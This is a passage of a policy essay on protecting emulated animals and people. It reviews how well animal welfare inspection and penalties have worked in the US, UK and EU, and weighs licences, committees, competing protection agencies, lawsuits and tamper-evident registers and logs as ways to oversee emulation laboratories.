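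The log should record what changed, who changed it, why, and when the change will end. Comparing the current brain with the reference copy would reveal some undeclared edits, but if the mouse can learn, learning will also have changed her brain. The log therefore has to separate changes made by the model's learning rules from those made by people. It should also cover signals from outside the brain, because holding the hunger signal at "full" removes a need as effectively as editing neurons would.

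To test the conditions, the laboratory would start a copy of the unedited mouse and let her move freely between the proposed cage and a standard one for several days. If she avoided the proposed cage or worked to get out of it, the laboratory would have to improve it. Testing the edited mouse wouldn't show that the cage was adequate, since the edit might be the reason she stayed. The test is less useful for medical treatment, because a mouse can't know that an unpleasant injection today will prevent a seizure next week, so reviewers would have to judge the treatment on her behalf.

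A laboratory could still avoid the rule by breeding living mice with little urge to dig and emulating one of them. The log would be empty, and the unedited copy might be happy on a bare floor. As with the blind hens, nobody would have taken anything from her. A code could make this pointless by requiring sawdust in every mouse's cage, whether or not she digs in it.

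## How well animal welfare inspection has worked

Rules about sawdust and edit logs protect an emulated mouse only if somebody checks that the laboratory follows them and acts when it doesn't. Governments have inspected laboratories and farms for decades, and their record is the best available guide to how a code for emulations would work. Animals can go unprotected because the law doesn't cover them, because inspectors miss a breach, or because the keeper suffers no real consequence. Each problem needs its own remedy, whether that is broader legal coverage, better inspection or larger fines.

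### Which animals American law covers

Congress passed the Animal Welfare Act in 1966, partly to stop the sale of stolen pets to laboratories. Later amendments added more warm-blooded animals used in research, along with animals in zoos, circuses and commercial breeding, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for legislators, *Oversight and Enforcement of the Animal Welfare Act* (2025). The Act has never covered reptiles, amphibians or fish.

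For decades the Department of Agriculture excluded rats, mice and birds from the Animal Welfare Act by regulation. In 2000 it settled a lawsuit by agreeing to include them, but research organisations objected to the cost and paperwork, and in 2002 Congress amended the act to exclude those bred for research.

Sellars and Sebo (2024), in *How Should Treatment of Animals Beyond the Lab Factor Into Institutional Review?*, cite estimates that rodents make up 93% to 99% of American laboratory mammals, or between 10 million and 115 million animals a year. The range is wide because laboratories don't have to report animals that the Animal Welfare Act doesn't cover. The official count of covered animals was just over 751,000 for the 2025 fiscal year, according to the campaign group AAVS in *Support the Better CARE for Animals Act!*.

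Some animals are overlooked because they never take part in an experiment. Sellars and Sebo report that in 2017 laboratories in the European Union used about 9.4 million animals and bred roughly 14 million more that they did not use, often because the animals had the wrong genes or sex. American review committees focus on what happens during a study, and much less on breeding, transport and the decision to kill an animal afterwards.

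### Ethical review committees

Under the Animal Welfare Act, each research facility appoints its own ethical review committee, called an Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee. It must include a veterinarian and someone from outside the facility, but most members are usually employees. The committee approves experiments before they start, inspects the animal rooms every six months and checks that researchers follow the approved plans.

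In 2001 the psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog published a test of how consistent these committees were. They collected 150 research proposals that 50 American committees had recently reviewed, removed identifying details and sent each proposal to a second committee. The two committees agreed no more often than chance, even on proposals that involved pain or the animal's death. The test was somewhat artificial because a committee can normally question the researcher and knows its own laboratory's staff and equipment. Even so, whether a painful experiment went ahead seems to have depended a good deal on which committee read the proposal.

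Committees have also had trouble with their more routine duties. In 2014 the USDA's internal auditors, the Office of Inspector General, reported that over three years government vets had cited 531 research facilities, nearly half of the total, for failings by their committees. The most common failing was approving incomplete proposals, such as those that didn't describe how the animals would be killed or whose researchers hadn't properly looked for a less painful method. Vets also cited 46 facilities because researchers had departed from the approved plan. At one laboratory in Maryland, the auditors saw researchers drop chili flakes into an animal's eyes to make them water, although the committee had approved placing a few flakes on the cheek.

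### What inspectors miss

The department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) must inspect every registered research facility at least once a year, without warning. It makes most of these visits. In the 2024 fiscal year, it carried out about 9,700 inspections, including more than 1,200 at research facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The number of places to inspect has grown faster than the number of inspections. Faunalytics' *Trends In Animal Welfare Act Enforcement In The United States* reports 11,785 licensed or registered businesses and 7,670 inspections in 2021, compared with more than 17,500 businesses in 2024. The number of APHIS inspectors and supervisors fell from 130 in 2024 to 115 in March 2025. CM Law Library Blog's *U.S. APHIS Inspector Shortage Threatens Animal Welfare Act Oversight* cites 77 inspectors, apparently excluding supervisors,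 for about 900 research facilities and thousands of zoos, breeders and transporters. The USDA says in WTAQ's *USDA Announces Actions Marking New Era of Companion Animal Welfare* (2026) that it has since hired 12 vets and given 98 inspectors refresher training.

Inspections are not always thorough. For the 2014 report, auditors accompanied 20 government vets and found that 18 had skipped some of the records they were supposed to review, usually for lack of time. One of those records is the annual report in which a laboratory states how many animals it used and how much pain they suffered. The auditors checked 29 laboratories and found that 13 had put animals in the wrong pain category or couldn't produce documents to support their figures. Over three years, inspectors had cited fewer than 6% of facilities nationwide for such errors. If the 29 laboratories were typical, inspectors caught fewer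 than one in seven of the laboratories that misreported.

The vets also spent time inspecting the wrong facilities. Between 2001 and the audit, they made at least 500 full inspections of 107 facilities that had not used a covered animal for more than two years, because department policy required the same inspection at every facility.

A more recent audit looked at dog breeders, whom the same agency inspects under the same act. USDA Office of Inspector General's *Animal Care Program Oversight of Dog Breeder Inspections* (2025) reports that 29% of inspections were late, partly because the scheduling software miscalculated the dates. More than half of the routine inspections that auditors watched left something out, such as medicines, vaccination records or some of the cages. On one visit, two inspectors didn't notice that the dogs had no water until the auditors pointed it out, and only one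 then recorded it as a breach.

Inspectors can also become too familiar with the places they visit. Rise for Animals' *Animal Research News Roundup* (2026) reports that the same two inspectors led 46 of 48 inspections at Marshall BioResources, a large breeder of research animals with a "clean" record. That doesn't prove they overlooked anything, since the breeder may be well run, but a different inspector would have been a useful check. At Ridglan Farms, a Wisconsin breeder of research beagles, the state did provide a second check. CBS News' *Thousands of beagles bred for research get a new life* covers the release of more than 2,000 dogs from the farm in 2026, after nearly 500 state violations and no federal enforcement.

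### Narrower inspections for accredited laboratories

Many laboratories pay for private accreditation by AAALAC International. In 2018 APHIS asked the public whether it should inspect accredited laboratories less often. Most respondents were opposed, some because AAALAC gets its members and most of its money from the organisations it accredits. That May, APHIS announced it would not adopt new criteria for relying on private inspectors.

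The agency changed its inspections anyway the following February, as the Fourth Circuit recounts in *Rise for Animals v. Gary Washington* (2025). Each year, inspectors at an accredited laboratory were to check only the animals, the buildings or the paperwork, in rotation, and switch to a full inspection if they found serious enough problems. An internal email to staff read, "We are using a low-key approach." The policy became public only because campaigners sued for the agency's records.

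Rise for Animals and the Animal Legal Defense Fund then challenged the policy in court. In July 2025 the appeals court dismissed the case because the groups had no legal right to the additional information that full inspections might have produced. The court didn't decide whether a partial inspection satisfies the act's requirement to inspect every year. A duty to inspect in a new code would do little if nobody outside the agency could enforce it.

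The department said it made the change because accredited laboratories generally have better compliance records, according to a statement quoted in Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Challenging the USDA’s Secret Policy on Laboratory Inspections*. But the anti-vivisection group AAVS found that accredited laboratories were 42% of those inspected and 73% of those cited for the most serious violations. This comparison alone is weak, because accredited laboratories tend to be large and a laboratory with more animals has more chances to break a rule. However, an analysis published in 2014 by Justin Goodman and colleagues, some of whom worked for the campaign group PETA, adjusted for the number of animals and still found more violations at accredited sites. Accredited laboratories may do more difficult experiments, which could explain the difference, but the available figures don't support inspecting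 them less thoroughly.

AAALAC visits each laboratory once every three years and doesn't send its findings to the department. If government inspectors look only at paperwork one year and only at buildings the next, an animal could spend its whole life in an accredited laboratory without either body examining it.

### Penalties before and after 2024

Laboratories have often paid little for the breaches inspectors found. The department's auditors found in 1995, and again in 2005, that some businesses regarded fines as a normal cost of doing business. By 2012 the average fine was 86% below the legal maximum, even though the cases the auditors examined involved deaths and other serious harm. Part of the reason was a standard 75% discount for settling without a hearing.

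Officials could lower a fine further by finding that the offender had acted in good faith or by counting fewer violations. A Missouri laboratory paid $3,000 after a technician sent a cage through an industrial washer with a chinchilla still inside. Officials had reduced the fine for good faith because the laboratory had itself reported the death and changed its procedures. A breeder admitted leaving a dog with exposed leg bones for at least seven days. The act makes each day a separate offence, but officials counted only one. Counting seven would have added $22,286 to the breeder's fine.

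Fines almost disappeared after June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *SEC v. Jarkesy*. The court ruled that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial if the financial regulator wants to fine them. The Department of Agriculture had always imposed animal welfare fines through its own administrative judges, without juries. The Animal Welfare Institute counted 63 fines in the 15 months before the ruling and five afterwards, according to Courthouse News' *Study says Supreme Court ruling led to less Animal Welfare Act enforcement* (2025). Faunalytics reports that none of the five was against a research facility.

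The department's own figures show the change. They come from the Congressional Research Service for 2024 and APHIS's *Enforcement Summaries* for 2025, and they cover breeders, dealers and exhibitors as well as laboratories.

| Animal Welfare Act enforcement | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases opened | 209 | 240 |
| Official warnings | 134 | 275 |
| Penalties agreed in settlements | $461,675 | $0 |
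| Penalties imposed by order | $606,583 | $5,500 |
| Licences suspended or revoked | 16 | 3 |

Lawyers disagree about whether the *Jarkesy* ruling applies to animal welfare. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents the owners of a Florida animal auction, argues in *Federal lawsuit filed to stop the USDA's unconstitutional in-house tribunals* that they should not face fines of up to $14,575 per violation without "a real court". The law professor Delcianna Winders told Courthouse News that *Jarkesy* concerned fraud, which courts have tried since the country's founding, whereas animal welfare offences are a modern creation that Congress can assign to an agency. In August 2025 a federal court in North Carolina upheld the USDA's tribunals in a case about horses, as Robbins (2025) reports in *Court rules against horse owner's constitutional challenge to USDA adjudication structure*.

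The ruling doesn't fully explain the drop. Settlements are voluntary, and APHIS still collected $869,947 in settlements under its other laws in 2025. But an offender has less reason to settle if the agency can't take the case further. According to Rise for Animals, the Animal Welfare Act gives the department no way to seek fines in an ordinary court.

Laboratories are the hardest to penalise in any other way, because the department can suspend or revoke the licence of a breeder or a zoo but can't take away a research facility's registration. Its other option is a warning, which carries no penalty. In 2024 Alpha Genesis, a company that breeds monkeys for research, received its third official warning in ten years, after 22 monkeys died.

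### The Envigo case

The largest penalty in the act's history shows that enforcement can work, though it took a department other than Agriculture. Envigo ran a site in Cumberland, Virginia, that bred beagles for laboratories. From the summer of 2021, agriculture inspectors recorded dozens of violations there, including untreated injuries, nursing mothers left without food and hundreds of unexplained puppy deaths. The Department of Agriculture didn't fine the company or suspend its licence.

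AAALAC had accredited the site, but in May 2022 the Justice Department sued, and agents with a search warrant seized 145 dogs in urgent need of care. A court then stopped most of the site's work, and rescue groups found homes for about 4,000 beagles. Two years later the company pleaded guilty to conspiring to break the Animal Welfare Act, and a related company admitted to water pollution. The law firm Crowell & Moring cites a penalty of $35 million in *Federal Agencies Ordered to Prioritize Animal Welfare Enforcement* (2026).

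Inspectors detected the problems at Envigo, so the failure lay in the penalties. The case also depended on prosecutors willing to devote a great deal of time to it, which they can't do for every laboratory that receives a warning. Since early 2026 the Justice Department has promised to bring more cases, and it quickly obtained a court order that stopped a Michigan animal dealer from trading. Most of the new effort concerns dogs. The Agriculture Department says it revoked five licences and suspended six in 2026, and has more than doubled its enforcement actions.

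In October 2026, two weeks after the agriculture secretary promised a crackdown in Iowa, the department's lawyers argued in a case about Iowa dog breeders that the act doesn't require the department to enforce it at all, according to The Cherokee Chronicle Times' *U.S. Department of Agriculture argues it’s not required to enforce Animal Welfare*. They may be legally right, since American courts usually let agencies choose which cases to pursue. But that means the present effort could end whenever the department's priorities change.

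### Laboratories in Britain and the European Union

British law covers mice, so coverage is a much smaller problem there. A laboratory needs licences for its premises, for each project and for each person who carries out procedures. The Home Office can withdraw any of them, a power that American inspectors lack.

How well inspectors detect violations is harder to judge. Scientists in Great Britain carried out about 2.6 million procedures in 2024, most of them on mice. The Home Office unit that regulates them recorded roughly 170 cases of non-compliance in 2023, or about one for every 15,000 procedures. Typical cases involved animals left without food or water, or work that went beyond what a licence allowed. Laboratories reported most of the cases themselves, and most cases ended in advice or a reprimand.

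Self-reporting on that scale can be a good sign, because it suggests that staff admit mistakes and expect fair treatment. It also means the total gives little information about laboratories that don't report their mistakes. In 2021 the Home Office shifted from frequent visits by an inspector who knew the site towards planned audits of how each laboratory manages compliance. The unit then had few people to look at animals directly. In 2025 the government said it would raise the number of inspectors from the equivalent of 14.5 full-time posts to 22.

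The European directive on animals in science requires each country to inspect at least a third of its laboratories every year, and all of those that keep primates. A laboratory without primates may therefore go three years between inspections, which is longer than most laboratory mice live. Some visits must be unannounced. Each country runs its own inspections and sets its own penalties, so breach counts are hard to compare across countries.

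Undercover workers exposed some of the worst cases in Europe. In April 2021 the campaign group Cruelty Free International released footage from Vivotecnia, a testing company in Madrid, that appeared to show staff hitting, taunting and cutting into conscious animals. The regional government suspended the company's work within days but later allowed it to resume. Official inspectors had visited the company before the footage was released. Even frequent visits would probably have missed such behaviour, because people don't taunt animals in front of an inspector.

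### Farms

Farm inspectors have far more sites to cover. The Animal Law Foundation, a British charity, published figures in 2022 and 2024 that it had obtained from public authorities under freedom of information law. It found that officials inspected fewer than 3% of the UK's roughly 300,000 farms in a year, and that only about 1% of the farms they found in breach faced prosecution. At 3% a year, a farm would be inspected on average once every 33 years if officials chose at random.

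Inspectors concentrate on complaints and farms they consider risky, so the rate at which they find breaches doesn't show how common breaches are on other farms. Many of the 300,000 farms are also small, and a visit to one large poultry company may cover more animals than visits to a hundred smallholdings. The figures are good evidence that most farmers can expect no official visit for many years, but weak evidence about how most farm animals fare.

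In 2018 the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the European Union spends its money, published a report on farm animal welfare based on visits to Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania. The auditors found progress on some rules, especially the requirement to keep pregnant sows in groups and the ban on barren cages for laying hens. They found much less progress on long journeys, slaughter without proper stunning and the routine docking of pigs' tails. Farmers can lose part of their European subsidies for breaking welfare rules, but the auditors found that the deductions did not always match the seriousness of the breach.

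Tail docking is probably the clearest case of a well-known rule that few farmers follow. A European Union ban dating from the 1990s allows farmers to dock tails only if biting has injured pigs on the farm and the farmer has first tried to prevent it, for instance by providing straw or reducing crowding. Yet in 2007 the European Food Safety Authority estimated that farmers docked more than 90% of the Union's pigs, and a survey of 24 European countries published in 2018 put the average at 77%. Sweden and Finland have nearly ended the practice under stricter national bans, which shows that commercial farms can manage without it.

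Any inspector can see that a pig has no tail, so detection isn't the problem. The law contains an exception that requires judgement, and many farms satisfy it with a vet's letter stating that biting is a risk. Inspectors have been reluctant to reject these letters because undocked pigs in barren pens do bite one another, sometimes severely. Governments have also worried that farmers who had to provide more space and straw would lose business to countries that didn't enforce the rule.

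The ban on barren hen cages went differently. When it took effect in January 2012, 13 member states had not fully complied. The European Commission began legal action against all of them, and in 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled against the last two, Italy and Greece. By then nearly all the old cages had gone. The ban had a fixed date and no exception for farmers who claimed to need the cages, and inspectors could check compliance by walking into the shed. But it only regulated what farmers provided, so it didn't guarantee that the hens in the new cages were well.

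### Private certification

Private schemes visit farms much more often than governments do. Members of Red Tractor, Britain's largest scheme, can expect a visit from an assessor about every 12 to 18 months. A farm that fails can lose its certificate and can then no longer sell to supermarkets that require one, which may cost it more than a fine.

The evidence is mixed but mostly favourable. In 2012 Amy KilBride and colleagues compared several years of government inspection results in Britain and found that certified farms were more likely than uncertified ones to comply with welfare law. The schemes may not explain the whole difference, because good farmers may be more willing to join. In 2003 David Main and colleagues examined the cows on 53 dairy farms, about half of them in the RSPCA's Freedom Food scheme. Cows on the certified farms were cleaner and had less mastitis, but more of them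 had injured hocks and knees.

Certification also has a conflict of interest, because the scheme depends on fees from the farms it inspects. In 2024 activists published footage of sick and injured animals from dozens of farms in RSPCA Assured, as Freedom Food is now called. A review commissioned by the RSPCA concluded that the scheme was broadly working, and the RSPCA promised more unannounced visits. Envigo's accreditation is a more serious case of the same problem. On this record, private schemes are a useful addition to government inspection but don't justify reducing it.

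### The case for the inspectors

People who run inspection systems object that critics count the wrong things. They say most breaches are minor, such as a torn floor or an out-of-date record, and the quickest way to help the animals is to get the breaches corrected. APHIS's *Animal Welfare Act Enforcement* explains that inspectors normally set a deadline for correcting a problem and start an investigation only if the facility misses it. A department spokesperson told Courthouse News that an official warning can encourage compliance and deter future offences. Prosecution is slower. In 2011 the agency took an average of 632 days to investigate and resolve a case, though by 2014 the average had fallen to 328.

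Inspectors can also point out that few breaches may mean most people obey the law. Faunalytics' *Audit Reveals Widespread Animal Suffering In U.S. Labs* counts 78 American laboratories with recorded violations in 2024, out of roughly 900. Housing has also improved a good deal. European hens have nests and perches they lacked in 2011, and European mice have had nesting material or shelter since the 2010 directive, although almost no farmer or scientist went to court over either change.

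The argument for informal correction is strong, but it depends on a credible threat of penalties. Regulators in many fields start with advice and penalize only those who ignore it, and the advice works partly because penalties can follow. Of the 78 American laboratories, only four were fined, although 29 had also broken the rules the year before and advice had evidently not been enough for them.

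The argument that low citation rates show compliance is weaker. If auditors find errors in 13 of 29 laboratories while inspectors cite fewer than 6%, a clean record is poor evidence of compliance. A regulator could settle this by sending a second team, unannounced, to a random sample of places that had just passed. Few have done so on any scale, so critics and defenders both rely on figures that could reflect either good care or poor detection.

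### What the record predicts for emulations

#### Excluded subjects

Lawmakers excluded mice from the American act because mice were so numerous and regulating their use would cost money. Both reasons would apply more strongly to emulations, since a laboratory could make a thousand copies in an afternoon. If a code lets a legislature leave out the most numerous subjects, emulated mice are likely to be the first excluded. Nobody would then count them, so nobody would know how many subjects were unprotected.

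Failed emulations are the most likely to go unnoticed. A team will probably start and discard many faulty versions before it has a mouse emulation good enough to study, and these may suffer more than the finished version. They resemble the 14 million surplus animals in European laboratories, which fall largely outside the review of experiments. To protect them, a code would have to apply before the first approved study.

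A welfare code for emulations would also have to say who is responsible. In the Iowa lawsuit, campaigners say the department approved another person to breed dogs at the same address within days of one breeder losing his licence. A laboratory that lost its licence to run emulations could send its saved mouse emulation to a company in another country within minutes.

#### Rare visits

Complete logs would show some of what happens between visits, but American vets already skip records for lack of time. A year's log of a thousand emulated mice would be far longer than anything they read now, so software would have to do most of the reading. Relying on software also carries risks. According to the dog breeder audit, an error in the scheduling program made inspections late, some by more than a year.

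Undercover workers would be less useful in protecting emulations. Vivotecnia's staff mistreated animals where a colleague with a camera could film them, but someone could hurt an emulated mouse by typing a command alone at home. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning that emulations could suffer "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". A copy that somebody took home would not appear in any register or log.

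#### Self-reporting

A laboratory that runs emulations would write the log, choose the software that monitors distress and classify its own experiments. American laboratories already classify their own animal experiments, and nearly half of those audited did so incorrectly or couldn't support their figures. A Texas laboratory reported that most of its primates had received pain relief, regardless of what had happened to them. The equivalent for an emulation laboratory would be to label every run "pain blocked" without checking that the block had worked.

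It is also easy to discourage honest reporting or waste the information it provides. According to News From The States, American inspectors were once told to leave violations out of their reports if a breeder or dealer had disclosed them, until a legal challenge ended the practice. This policy rewarded disclosure but hid the violations from the public. A better rule would reduce the penalty for a laboratory that promptly reported a fault, but still publish the fault.

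Review committees would probably be less consistent about emulations than about animals. The committees that Plous and Herzog tested disagreed even though they had years of experience with living rats and mice. Members deciding whether to approve a painful run would also have to judge how likely the emulation was to feel anything, and experts differ widely on that.

#### Fines below the profit

A fine deters a breach only if the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds the money the breach saves. Suppose the American maximum of $14,575 applied to an emulated mouse, with the 86% reduction that auditors found in 2012 and the 5% chance of a fine that laboratories with recorded violations faced in 2024. The expected fine for a recorded violation would be about $100. A laboratory could save more than that by not simulating realistic sawdust in a few long runs. Bad publicity and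 lost grants would add to the deterrent, though not always by much. National Geographic's *Toothless and 'paltry'* describes a university that the Department of Agriculture fined less than 2% of the maximum and later awarded more than $12 million for agricultural research.

How officials count violations would matter even more for emulations than it did for the dog with the injured leg. If a fault hurt a thousand copies overnight while they ran at a thousand times normal speed, each copy would suffer for more than a year of its own time. An official who counted one fault on one day would record a single offence. Counting every day each copy experienced would produce more than 300,000 offences. At the maximum American rate, the fine would be several billion dollars, which no court would impose for an accident. A code would need a scale of penalties between these extremes. It would also need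 to let inspectors stop a laboratory from running emulations at all, a power American inspectors have never had over laboratories that use animals.

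## Who would set and inspect standards for emulations

No government has yet made anyone responsible for the welfare of emulations. In 2013 the philosopher John Basl, quoted by Chomanski, pointed out that research on artificial consciousness was "not subject to oversight designed to protect research subjects". He expected researchers to pay less attention to their subjects' welfare as a result. A state could license the work, or leave oversight to institutional committees, private accreditors, the courts or the developers. These arrangements differ in who would notice harm and what they could do about it.

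### State licences

Britain's system of separate licences for projects, people and sites could be extended to emulations. Bostrom notes that every licensed site must also have an Animal Welfare and Ethical Review Body. The project licence could state the number of runs, the most suffering permitted and the maximum speed. Anyone who may start, edit or copy a run would need a personal licence. If the government withdrew it, that person couldn't carry on at another laboratory.

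The site licence suits emulations poorly, because an emulation doesn't need a particular building. A fourth licence, for the saved model, would help. It would name a responsible person, and its conditions would apply to every copy, wherever it ran.

Birch proposes a licence for companies that try to create sentience candidates, or whose work carries even a small risk of doing so. To get one, a company would have to sign a code of good practice that included norms of transparency, and might have to help pay for writing it. He proposes a similar scheme for farming animals that have no welfare regulations yet, such as insects.

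This licence would apply whatever the company intended or believed. A team that emulated a mouse to study epilepsy would need one even if it never asked whether the emulated mouse could suffer. Metzinger, by contrast, has called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial experience or knowingly risks it. Birch questions the word "knowingly", because most AI researchers don't believe they are running that risk but could still be reckless, like a drunk driver who thinks he is driving safely.

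"Even a small risk" is a vague trigger that could cover almost any large model of neurons. A regulator could start with complete, neuron-by-neuron emulations, which are easier to define. The proposal mentions only companies, but the regulator should also cover universities and private individuals. Companies that pay for a code may expect a say in what it requires. The citizens' assemblies that Birch favours would give them less control, because assembly members would judge whether each precaution was acceptable in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies.

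### Committees, accreditors and funders

Basl's remark supports having ethical review committees set and inspect the standards. Most research universities already have these committees, so the arrangement would be quick to set up. But the committee belongs to the institution that wants the results, and few committees have a member who could read an emulation's code. Chomanski cites several reviews that found no workable way to measure how well the equivalent boards for human research protect people. Those boards may still work, but the lack of evidence makes it hard to justify relying on committees alone, especially since animal committees have judged the same proposals so inconsistently.

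Private accreditation has an advantage over a national licence because it can cross borders. AAALAC already accredits laboratories in dozens of countries and could apply one standard for emulations in all of them. But accreditation would still be voluntary, and laboratories would pay the organization that inspects them.

Funders and journals could act without waiting for a new law. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) recommends this approach for brain tissue grown in a dish. It asks regulators, tissue banks, funders, journal editors and neuroscience groups to write guidance together, including a shared definition of sentience. The Council warns that researchers currently have no common understanding of which safeguards they need or what research is off limits.

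A similar alliance could write standards for emulations, and its members could refuse to fund or publish anyone who ignored them. The alliance would have had little influence over Eon, a private company whose fly emulation became famous through social media. The Carboncopies Foundation criticised that way of announcing results because it avoids peer review.

### The case against a single protector

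Chomanski doubts that any central institution would protect emulations reliably. He starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one person is vulnerable to another if the first lacks something they need to flourish, only the second can supply it, and the second is free to refuse. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so someone is less vulnerable if several independent people could supply what they need, if they need it less, or if rules limit the supplier's freedom to refuse.

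An emulation is extremely vulnerable by this definition, because its operator supplies everything it needs and can change or erase it at will. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, whom he quotes, say such an operator has "godlike powers" and therefore "the obligations of a god". An emulated person could have an adult's mind but be as dependent as a small child for their whole life.

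Chomanski tests whether it is wrong to create someone so dependent by imagining a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The child will carry a device that lets a man called Balthasar change their mood or intelligence, or kill them, by pressing a button. It is permissible for Balthasar to accept the offer in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in one where people enjoy causing suffering. The child is equally vulnerable in both worlds, so whether he may accept depends on how people can be expected to use their power. Chomanski reaches the same conclusion about emulated animals through a parallel story about stray kittens and puppies.

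Chomanski stresses that regulators, like other people, are mostly self-interested and often ignorant. If we could count on officials to put emulations first, we could count on the scientists too. He expects people to try to turn a licensing body to their own ends if its licences bring money or prestige. His closest precedent is child protection. He cites studies which found that compulsory reporting and official investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and emulations would lack even the bond that most children have with their parents. He doubts that many voters would learn enough about emulations to correct a bad regulator. He also rejects a total ban, because it would lose any benefits of the research and might create a black market.

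He is right that regulators are no better than other people, but they only need different interests from the people they regulate. A laboratory saves money by leaving out the virtual sawdust, while a salaried inspector does not. Capture happens when that difference disappears, for instance because inspectors hope to work for the laboratory later. Central rules can also succeed against a well-organised industry, as Europe's ban on barren hen cages did. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason to add other checks on a regulator, but a weaker reason to do without one.

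### Protectors for hire

For emulated people, Chomanski proposes competing protection agencies. An emulated person who could work would earn money and pay an agency to keep them safe, and could switch to another if it did its job badly. Rival agencies would also have a reason to look for emulations without proper protection, since each would be a possible customer. Emulated people might also choose their citizenship, so that governments would compete to treat them well in return for taxes.

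An agency paid by the emulated person has an advantage over accreditation, because its income doesn't come from the laboratory. But this works only if the emulated person can reach an agency. Whoever controls the computer could block their messages, keep their wages or restore them to a moment before they thought of complaining. A law would first have to guarantee them contact with the outside world and a way to leave, and the state would have to enforce it. The access an agency would need to the computer to protect its client would also let it harm them. An emulated person who couldn't find paid work would have no protector.

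### Lawsuits on behalf of animals

An emulated animal can't hire anyone to act on its behalf. Chomanski suggests letting other people sue operators who abuse emulated animals and keep part of the damages. The threat of a lawsuit would deter operators, and the money would give outsiders a reason to look for abuse.

He admits that it would also give them a reason to want abuse. Suppose a court awards $100 for each unapproved painful run, and the person who sues keeps a quarter. A technician who reports the problem after ten runs gets $250, but one who waits for a thousand runs gets $25,000. The False Claims Act in the United States creates a similar incentive by letting private citizens sue companies that defraud the federal government and usually keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. A court can reduce the share of someone who planned and initiated the fraud, but this doesn't address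 people who only watch the harm grow. A law on emulations could pay a fixed reward, reduced for each day the claimant knew about the abuse and didn't report it.

The American law also suggests a way for outsiders to get into court. In 2000 the Supreme Court accepted that a citizen can sue under it because the government has assigned them part of its claim. The campaigners who challenged narrower laboratory inspections had no such assignment. If breaching the code led to a penalty owed to the government, a legislature could let citizens sue for that penalty on the same basis.

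Chomanski suggests that liability insurers might limit the temptation to profit from abuse. An insurer would want to inspect laboratories and charge careless ones more. But it loses money only when a claim succeeds, so it gains nothing by finding suffering that would otherwise stay hidden. It might even advise laboratories to keep fewer records.

Lawsuits can't replace a regulator, because a judge needs a definition of abuse and claimants need evidence. Lawsuits would be most useful if a regulator set clear standards but failed to enforce them.

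### What inspection would need

Any inspector, public or private, would need a register of models, a log that nobody can secretly rewrite, and a way to find runs that appear in neither.

#### The register

The register would list each saved state, the animal it came from, the person responsible and the permitted uses. It would also hold a digital fingerprint of each state, a short number that a program calculates from the whole file. Altering even one connection in the emulated mouse's brain would change the fingerprint, so an inspector could quickly confirm that the file on a server is the registered one.

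Fingerprints don't help inspectors find disguised copies, because an evader can change a file's fingerprint by altering one connection. An inspector who found a suspicious file would have to compare its wiring with that of registered models. Journals could encourage registration by refusing to publish research on unregistered emulations, as leading medical journals have done since 2005 for clinical trials that weren't registered in advance.

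#### The log

Fingerprints can also protect the log if each one depends on the one before:

fingerprint of entry *n* = H(fingerprint of entry *n* − 1, entry *n*)

H is the calculation that produces the fingerprint. If someone edits an old entry, every later fingerprint stops matching. The laboratory could still recalculate them all, so it should send the latest one to the regulator every few minutes. The regulator can then tell if the laboratory changes earlier entries.

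This makes later changes to the log detectable, but a technician could still make a false entry. If the log records the starting state, every input and every random number, an inspector can rerun the same stretch and compare the results. But replaying a painful hour could cause the pain again. Inspectors should therefore replay a few seconds at a time, mostly from ordinary days, and painful stretches only when they have reason to suspect a false entry.

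In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg suggests encrypted emulations and tamper-resistant hardware. Such hardware could be made to run the mouse only while writing the log. Encryption would keep thieves out, but inspectors would need a key, which they could misuse. Chomanski objects that the people enforcing these protections would be no more trustworthy than the operators. That is true, but the hardware would at least stop a technician working alone from starting an unlogged run.

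#### Unregistered runs

In a licensed laboratory, an inspector can compare the log with the total time the computers could have run. Ten servers can run for a combined 240 hours a day, so if the log accounts for only 180, the laboratory has to explain the other 60. Electricity bills would help show whether the servers were idle for those hours.

Secret laboratories are harder to find. Chomanski tentatively suggests monitoring energy use, and points out that large projects need many staff, who may talk. Both ideas would work better against the team that made the first mouse emulation than against somebody running a copy. A server with eight current graphics processors should have enough memory for a mouse brain with simplified neurons. It draws roughly ten kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car, and a power meter can't distinguish an emulated mouse from any other heavy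 program. Energy monitoring might reveal thousands of copies in one place, but not one copy running on its own.

### Models anyone can download

A site licence would achieve little once a model is public, as the virtual flies of 2026 show. Eon assembled its fly largely from other people's published work, as the Carboncopies Foundation points out. The engineers who made virtual flies play video games in September needed only public data and an ordinary computer, so inspectors would have had no laboratory to visit.

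Requiring every hobbyist to register such a fly would be excessive, because these models fall well short of emulations. A code should, however, require approval before anyone releases a complete emulation of a fly or mouse, because nobody could recall it once people had downloaded it. The makers could keep the full model on registered servers, where outside researchers would submit experiments and receive the results. The servers would then record every run in the log and could block experiments that broke the code.

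Restricting access also makes it harder for outsiders to check claims about emulations. The Carboncopies Foundation wants anyone who claims to have uploaded an animal to publish open-source code and data that others can audit. Public code and data let outsiders work out how little the wiring contributed to many of the September demonstrations. One compromise is to publish the software and the fidelity tests but hold back the data needed to run the complete animal. There is still time to make this choice for flies, because the public map doesn't include the strength of each synapse.

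### Borders and trade secrets

A country might attract laboratories by narrowing its definition of abuse. Chomanski raises this "race to the bottom" in a note and says he isn't sure how to solve it. This is a serious problem for his approach because he also wants governments to compete for emulated citizens. Competition could help emulated people, who would choose where to live, but laboratories would choose where to keep emulated mice, so governments would compete to please the laboratories.

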